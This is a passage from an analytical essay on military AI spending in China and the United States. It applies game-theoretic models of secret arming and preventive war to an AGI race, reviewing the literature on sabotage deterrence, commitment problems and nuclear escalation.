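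The total is almost certainly too low, because it leaves out classified contracts and some notices from early 2023. McFaul and colleagues also counted anything that supports AI or autonomous technology, including logistics systems, virtual reality and factory robots, and some of these may add little to China's strength in a war.

The trend may be more useful than the total. The number of notices rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a 20% increase (the report gives 16%). Their value rose 12.5%. But if the military began to classify more of its contracts, published spending could fall while real spending grew.

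In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of requests for proposals from the same two years. The Chinese military wanted AI to help commanders make decisions, improve sensors and combine data from different sources. These requests reveal more about its aims than the contract prices do, but they do not show whether the systems worked.

### Counting America's military AI

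The American figures are much larger, but they depend heavily on what counts as AI. For the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, which it had never before listed as a separate category, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. The request included $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft and $1.7 billion for uncrewed ships. In *Pentagon's $13.4B AI Budget Sets Defense Spending Record*, Almeida (2026) calls the whole sum an AI budget but puts spending on AI and automation technology itself at only $200 million, about 1.5% of the total.

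The Pentagon's autonomy funding was also hard to trace. Sherman (2025) had to search the budget documents for words such as "autonomous" to find it (*Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*).

The request for 2027 is far larger. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes:

| Purpose | Request |
|---|---|
| AI infrastructure, such as computing centres | $46.0 billion |
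| "AI-Enabled Deterrence" | $2.4 billion |
| Projects to speed up the use of AI | $0.5 billion |
| Drones and defences against them | $53.6 billion |

The department keeps the details of "AI-Enabled Deterrence" secret, so a rival can see the budget for this work but not what it is meant to produce.

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports a request of $54.6 billion for the department's autonomous warfare group, up from $225.9 million the year before. This appears to be the same $53.6 billion plus $1 billion from the regular budget, so adding the two figures would count the drone money twice. The Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026) lists a further $20.6 billion for other autonomous systems but gives no total for AI.

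The sums in the table are also only requests, and they are part of a one-time $350 billion package. *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) reported that leading Republicans on the congressional spending committees doubted the package would pass. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion of the package into the regular budget.

Other AI spending is never labeled as AI. Lackey, whose company sells military planning software, writes that commands pay for most such tools from the general accounts that also fund training and maintenance.

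Even the Pentagon has struggled to count its own AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the Pentagon's AI inventory left out classified activities. The Pentagon has since produced a plan for a better inventory and carried out six of GAO's seven recommendations. It expects to finish the last, which concerns who is responsible for what, by April 2027.

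In a later review, GAO left the Pentagon out of its count of agencies' AI uses because the Pentagon is exempt from some of the reporting rules. In a separate review of AI purchases, GAO found that a group of agencies, including the Pentagon, did not yet systematically collect lessons from those purchases. Most models of secret arming assume that a state knows its own strength, but a government that cannot list its AI projects may not know how much they add to its strength.

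### How companies supply the armed forces

The US military increasingly uses the same AI as civilians. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, which gives its staff commercial AI tools, starting with Google's Gemini. ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* reports 1.5 million users in June 2026, up from 80,000 at the launch. One official said AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. A tool used for such paperwork can spread quickly through a military without adding much to its strength in battle.

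In June 2026 President Trump ordered every part of the national security establishment to adopt AI faster. The Pentagon wants $1 billion for a fund to invest in technologies that take a long time to develop, including AI hardware. Many of these technologies have both civilian and military uses. Members of the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group already test software alongside the companies that make it.

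China has a formal policy, military-civil fusion, of bringing civilian companies and universities into military work. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China’s army wants to weaponize AI* describes subsidies and tax breaks for companies that adapt their products for military use. McFaul and colleagues studied the 338 organisations that had won at least two AI contracts. Nearly three quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, though many probably had less visible ties to the state. But 11 of the 15 largest winners were state-owned companies and research institutes with military links. McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether the policy had brought in the newcomers.

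Universities also win military AI contracts. According to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 such public contracts in 2023 and 2024, including one for tracking fast-moving targets and another for making drone swarms more sensitive to changes in radio frequencies.

### If arming pays for itself

Models of secret arming usually assume that arms cost money and are useful only in war. But companies build data centres because customers pay to use them. The argument below is a deduction from these models, not a published finding.

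In the two-level example, armed peace fails because each state could secretly skip arming, save the cost and still get half the prize. If civilian profits cover the whole cost, skipping it saves nothing. Each state can then arm, be sure that the other has armed too, and accept half the prize, since a war between them would bring each only 0.2.

Smaller profits are more dangerous because they make arming cheaper without making it free. Suppose arming costs 0.25 before any civilian profit:

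| Civilian profit | Remaining cost | Chance that each state arms | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 25% | 44% |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 75% | 94% |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 75% or 100% | 75% or 100% |
| More than 0.25 | Less than 0 | 100% | 0% or 100% |

The last two rows each have two equilibria. With a profit of 0.20, either both states are certain to arm and fight, or each arms 75% of the time and, when armed, accepts the offer a third of the time. With a profit above 0.25, both states arm and can settle peacefully, but they will fight if each expects the other to refuse. Negotiators who know that both sides are armed should be able to avoid this fight.

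The risk of war falls more gradually in the one-sided model, where B can adjust its offer. Arming costs A 10, and the risk of war is 25% without a civilian profit. A profit of 6 lowers the risk to 10%, and a profit of 10 removes it, because B then knows that A has armed and offers enough to prevent war. Peace is possible in both models once the profit covers the cost of arming, but the models differ on whether a smaller profit lowers the risk.

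If B can attack before the weapons are ready, civilian profits raise the risk of war. In Debs and Monteiro's two-period example, A sometimes doesn't invest because an attack would waste its investment of 10. If civilian profits covered that cost even after an attack, A would always invest. B would lose 36 by allowing the programme and only 20 by attacking, so it would always attack, and the risk of war would rise from 64% to 100%. Commercial AI would then resemble ordinary economic growth, which a rival cannot deter by threatening war. War would result from a commitment problem instead of uncertainty.

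### The hidden choice to divert

Even if civilian profits pay for a data centre, using it for military work has its own cost. The state gives up the money customers would have paid for the computers and has to adapt the software. Lackey's complaint that AI tools compete with training and maintenance for the same money suggests that this cost is real.

The theory of secret arming therefore still applies, with the diversion of data centres to military use as the hidden action. In the two-level example, the cost of arming becomes the business a state loses by diverting them. If strong civilian demand raises this cost to 0.30, neither state diverts and there is no war. If demand falls and the cost is only 0.15, the risk of war is 94%. A slump in the AI market could therefore be more dangerous than a boom, although the one-sided model would again give a different result.

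Uncertainty also depends on how quickly a state can convert commercial AI to military use. If it could convert its data centres within a day of talks failing, it would not have to decide beforehand, and its rival could assume that it would use them all in a war. Slower work, such as training models on military data and teaching crews to use them, has to start earlier. This is the part of conversion where a secret decision could leave a rival most uncertain, and satellites are least likely to reveal it.

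### When ordinary investment looks like arming

A rival can also mistake civilian investment for arming. In 1978 and 1979, American and Soviet negotiators discussed a ban on weapons that could destroy satellites. The Soviets repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which they feared could attack their satellites or drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. The Americans said they would not use the Shuttle against satellites but struggled to prove it. The Americans had similar worries about Soviet spacecraft, since a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it.

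In 1984 the Reagan administration reported that inspections could reveal too much about other American uses of space. This concern helped prevent an agreement, but neither side attacked.

False alarms can do more harm where an attack is a realistic option. In the version of Debs and Monteiro's model that includes false alarms, war became more likely as they became more common. If civilian projects set off alarms as often as military ones, B would learn nothing from an alarm and would be no better off than if it could not detect programmes at all. The risk of war would be 72%, and 44% of the wars would be against a state that was not arming.

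Military contracts are an imperfect guide to which civilian projects are dangerous. McFaul and colleagues found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one AI contract from the Chinese military, mostly for small sums. A rival state that treated all of them as part of the Chinese arms industry would probably include many whose work was mainly civilian, but if it ignored them all, it might miss the few that were militarily important.

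### Drawing a line between military and civilian AI

Governments can try to separate commercial and military AI by customer, for example by keeping American technology from companies and universities that supply China's military. McFaul and colleagues found that the United States had not sanctioned the vast majority of the newer companies and research institutions in their data. They want the United States to restrict dangerous ties while allowing harmless research to continue, but admit that this involves difficult trade-offs. Sanctions lists are also hard to keep up to date because there are many suppliers and they change over time.

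Separate military data centres would be easier for a rival to count. The Pentagon's plan for government-owned AI infrastructure would create some, although its stated aim is to save money and improve performance. But the plan also pays for computing capacity that contractors own and run, and the military could still use commercial services. Counting only the government's own sites would therefore give a rival a minimum for the military's computing power but no upper limit.

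The history of rockets gives limited reason to hope that military and civilian AI will become easier to tell apart. Military and civilian rockets became easier to distinguish mainly because their missions needed different equipment, not because governments agreed to separate them. In AI, the American directives and China's military-civil fusion both bring military and civilian work closer together.

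Vaynman and Volpe doubt that the problem would be solved even if military uses of AI became distinct from civilian ones, because inspectors would still need to see inside the systems. They suggest that states limit how they use AI instead of what AI they possess. A state could then watch for harmful actions without inspecting its rival's code, but they acknowledge that it could respond only after the damage was done. These limits would also leave each state as unsure of its rival's strength as before, so they would not remove the uncertainty that leads to war in the models of secret arming.

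## Studies of hidden AI progress and the risk of war

States have not fought a war over progress in AI, so researchers have no archives to check their theories against. They rely on scenarios, game theory and comparisons with nuclear weapons. Most researchers ask what would happen if one country were about to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or outperform people at most mental tasks, or superintelligence, which would far outperform them. The fear is that this country would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to get its way against any rival indefinitely.

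### When a state might attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether the race to AGI could lead to preventive war. The newsletter Import AI lists the four variables in their framework:

- what kind of shift in power leaders expect
- how well the available preventive measures would work
- how much those measures would cost
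- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable

The last variable has no counterpart in Debs and Monteiro's model. It matters because a government that expects to fight sooner or later gives up little by fighting now, while it is still strong.

Burdette and Demelash applied the framework to three scenarios in which pressure for preventive action might lead to war. They concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state would be more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think the change will be fast and the first country's lead will last. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes this comparison for preventive "attacks",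 a wider category than preventive war.

The history of nuclear weapons provides mixed evidence for the finding about monopolies. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years and did not go to war to preserve its monopoly.

Import AI suggested that advisers who convince government leaders that AI will be immensely powerful may help them prepare better for it, but may also make them more willing to attack.

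### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They preferred it to leaving developers unrestricted, to relying on every great power to stop voluntarily at a danger threshold, and to a single government project that sought a monopoly. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high extreme of estimates of the risk of preventive conflict, and Burdette at the low extreme.

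Under MAIM, intelligence services would have the difficult task of finding a rival's AI project and judging how close it was to success while there was still time to stop it. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, the threat of sabotage deters only if the probability of detection is high.

Three researchers at the American research organisation RAND evaluated the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack.

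Bas and Coe's 2012 model shows why the missing threshold matters. In their example, B should attack once its rival's chance of success in the current period passes about 14%. Suppose B's intelligence service can only narrow this chance to between 5% and 25%, with every value equally likely. The average is 15%, so B attacks, even though there is a 44% chance that the true figure is too low to justify it.

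In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that there may always be one who doesn't. They also expect any such arrangement to be temporary, because chips and algorithms will keep improving. A project that needs ten large data centres today might later need only one, which would be much easier to hide.

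Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) have since defended a central premise of MAIM, writing that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them" (quoted in Patell and Guest). A government that believed this might act on poor intelligence, because waiting for better evidence would seem even more dangerous. This willingness to act would answer the objection that states would never dare to attack, but it would also make mistaken attacks more likely.

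The objection about hundreds of targets is weaker against covert sabotage than against open war. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller, one of the three RAND critics, lists cheaper methods such as cyberattacks and assassinations. An attacker can choose the least protected part of the industry, and the victim may be unable to prove who was responsible. But Mueller also suggests that China might not want to attack. It could instead let American companies make the breakthroughs, steal the results and try to put them to better use.

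### Hidden progress and broken promises

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, by Delaney, applies Fearon's two explanations of war to superintelligence. Delaney sees private information as one source of danger because algorithms are much harder to observe than data centres. The paper expects this problem to grow as companies keep their best models internal for longer, though a state with spies inside its rival's leading project would still know a good deal.

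Delaney thinks the commitment problem is more serious. Other countries can normally punish a state that breaks a treaty, for instance by cutting trade, but they could do little to a state with a decisive strategic advantage.

Better information would not solve this, as an example without uncertainty shows. Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 100 in each period, and both know that A will make a breakthrough next period that leaves B with nothing from then on. War now would prevent the breakthrough and be worth 30 to B in every period, or 300 in total if B values each period at 90% of the one before. The most A can offer in the current period is the whole prize, worth only 100. B would accept 31 per period forever if it could trust A to keep sharing the prize, but it can't, so it attacks.

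Patell and Guest examined whether the United States could make such a promise believable. They warn that a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that has become far richer and stronger, and that the leaders who made the promise may change their minds or lose office. Even so, a rival might not need complete reassurance, because it may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that the United States would use it to threaten other countries' survival.

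Suppose a rival thinks each of three conditions for disaster has an even chance of being met, given the ones before it. It would put the overall chance of disaster at 12.5%. A policy that halved its fear of American intentions would reduce this to about 6%, which might be low enough to prevent an attack. In this example, uncertainty about AI makes war less likely.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) modelled the race as a series of games and found that adding shared risks, such as misuse and misaligned AI, could create conditions for cooperation.

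### The size and speed of the shift

The models of preventive war require a shift in power large enough to be worth fighting over. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly. The expected results include new weapons of mass destruction and the ability to destroy a rival's forces with few losses.

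Fearon disagrees in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, arguing that AGI is unlikely to let any country conquer a rival that has nuclear weapons. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of America's population, yet its nuclear forces make it fairly secure against invasion. If a huge advantage in wealth and weapons does not let the United States overthrow the North Korean government, a further advantage from AI may not either. Fearon accepts that AI could matter more in fights over less vital territory, and that better targeting might help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan.

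Delaney puts the chance that sole possession of superintelligence would lead to a decisive advantage at more than 50%, but one of Delaney's readers who had investigated the question put it below 10%. Another expected superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses that spread too gradually to alarm anyone.

Estimates of timing vary just as much. In the same collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage predicted that AI would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, while Sarah Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that such estimates have been shortening quickly. Mueller points out that the risk of war depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on whether they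 are right.

### From a breakthrough to usable power

A better AI model does not immediately make a country stronger in war. Fearon notes that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm would require factories, and armed forces would have to learn to use the drones. Mueller expects AGI to take more than a few years to spread through major economies and militaries after it arrives.

This lag gives a rival more time to discover a secret breakthrough. Suppose the rival has a 20% chance of discovering it in any six-month period. If the breakthrough takes a year to yield military power, the chance of detection is 36%. If it takes three years, the chance is 74%, just above the 72% at which both secret investment and war stop in Debs and Monteiro's two-period example. Slow adoption could therefore keep the peace even if intelligence services were fairly poor.

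The lag between an AI breakthrough and its military use is probably shortest for cyberattacks, because hacking software needs no factory. A state could use a new tool soon after a model writes it, and its rival might learn of the breakthrough only from the attack.

A rival can also use the time to steal the technology and catch up. Brundage cites RAND research that found leading AI companies were years away from reliably defending themselves against sophisticated state attackers. If stolen models spread within months, no country would keep a large advantage for long, and countries would have less reason to fight over it.

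### The cost and effectiveness of a strike

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so an attack on either's AI programme could lead to nuclear war. An AI breakthrough would reduce the damage a country suffered in such a war only if that country could find and destroy its rival's nuclear forces first.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that AI will make this practical, although the article covers specific military uses of AI, not AGI. AI could help drones and sensors track missile launchers that move by road. But an attacker would have to follow launchers across a whole country at once and send their positions to its forces. By the time the weapons arrived, the launchers would have moved. Underwater drones tracking submarines would have little power and poor communications, and an attacker would need an enormous number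 of sensors.

Fearon adds that nobody could rehearse such an attack, so even an excellent AI system could not reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender could also respond by using decoys or smuggling nuclear weapons into the attacker's country.

Nuclear weapons therefore make a preventive war more damaging, perhaps enough to rule it out. To see how much depends on what leaders believe, suppose B would lose 360 if a rival gained a decisive advantage. B would lose 20 in an ordinary preventive war, as in Debs and Monteiro's example, and another 1,000 if the war led to a nuclear exchange. The table shows the greatest risk of nuclear war that B would accept to stop a programme it was sure existed.

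| B's estimate of the chance that the programme would bring a decisive advantage | If an attack is certain to stop it | If an attack works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6% | B never attacks |
| 50% | 16% | 7% |
| 100% | 34% | 16% |

A leader who shared the sceptical reader's view would almost never attack a nuclear power, but one who shared Delaney's might. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless computing, but they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Katzke and Futerman (2025) warn in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state might think it could keep a small attack from escalating, which in the table means believing that the nuclear risk is low.

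The cost of war may also explain why Burdette and Demelash thought a state was more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A state that is behind has to attack while existing nuclear forces still deter it. If AGI made those forces vulnerable, the state that had it could attack at a lower cost. That state would also have seen what AGI could do, so it would have fewer doubts about the value of keeping it from others.

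Even a false belief that nuclear forces had become vulnerable could be dangerous. Horowitz argues that states that are confident they can retaliate have less reason to take risks with AI in their nuclear forces, such as automating the systems that warn of an attack. In a commentary, LawAI similarly expects countries to adopt high-risk strategies if they fear losing the ability to threaten a nuclear strike.

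The right-hand column assumes that an attack works half the time, but the real rate may be lower. Bombs can destroy a data centre, but copies of the model and the people who know how to train it may survive elsewhere. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) urges the United States to make its AI industry more resilient without trying to slow progress. In Debs and Monteiro's model, less effective strikes also lead to fewer mistaken wars. The chip supply is more fragile, because a large share of the most advanced chips come from Taiwan, where the United States and China already have other reasons to fight.

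### What a rival would have to detect

A single detection probability for a whole AI programme would leave out the difference in how likely data centres and algorithms are to be detected. A state could exploit that difference by putting its effort where its rival is least likely to look.

Suppose A can gain the same advantage either by building a huge data centre, which B would detect 90% of the time, or by doing secret research on algorithms, which B would detect 20% of the time. Each costs 10, and success is worth 36 to A. If B attacked only when it had evidence, the data centre would be worth 3.6 to A on average before costs, and the research 28.8. The threat of attack would then deter A from building the data centre but not from doing the research, unless the research cost more than 28.8. DeepSeek's success with relatively few chips suggests that good research may not be very expensive,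 although most companies still seem to need large data centres to stay ahead.

Better satellites would therefore do little to prevent a mistaken attack if the decisive work was in algorithms. Mistaking commercial projects for military ones would add to the danger. Brundage suggests that countries explain how they use most of their large computing sites, which would leave less capacity unaccounted for. In the same collection, Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" that makes military AI easier to recognise, for example by requiring distinct hardware.

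### AI as a strong example of hidden arming

Cyber weapons fit Meirowitz and Sartori's theory especially well. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems. The rival could not prove this advantage without losing it, because the victim would then close the breach. Like B in the one-sided example, the victim might therefore offer too little and end up at war. AI could make these break-ins cheaper and more common without any change that satellites could detect.

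A secret training method could have a similar effect on a larger scale. A government that proved it had such a method might help its rivals copy it, and so would have good reason to stay silent. Tests of AI are also imprecise enough that two governments could study the same model and disagree about how much it added to a country's power.

Kreps compares the approach to AGI with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and clashed over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps thinks the long period of uncertainty before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival, and that faster progress could be safer if governments could see each other's test results and the scale of their training runs. The comparison supports the idea that uncertainty is dangerous, but those crises also had political causes, and none became an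 open war between the two countries.

### AI as a different kind of problem

Much of the uncertainty about AI is not private information, because nobody knows what superintelligence could do.

In the one-sided example, war is worth 50 to A if it is weak and 70 if it is strong. Suppose A has an AI weapon with a 50% chance of working, and neither side knows whether it will. War is then worth 60 to A on average. B can offer 60 and be sure A will accept, so there is no war. Fearon even thinks AI-enabled hacking could make states slightly more cautious, because neither side could be sure its own systems would work.

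The assumption that each state is a single actor may also be wrong. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds it somewhat accurate for China but notes that many private companies make the key decisions in the United States. An American company might make a breakthrough without its government knowing, and the government could not then use it to bargain. However, rivals may not distinguish between private companies and the government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private developer, as part of American state power.

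Inspections should help if the main danger is hidden progress, but if the main danger is that no state can promise to restrain itself after a breakthrough, they could show a rival when to attack. Delaney thinks more transparency would probably make war less likely, but accepts that what a country learned could alarm it more.
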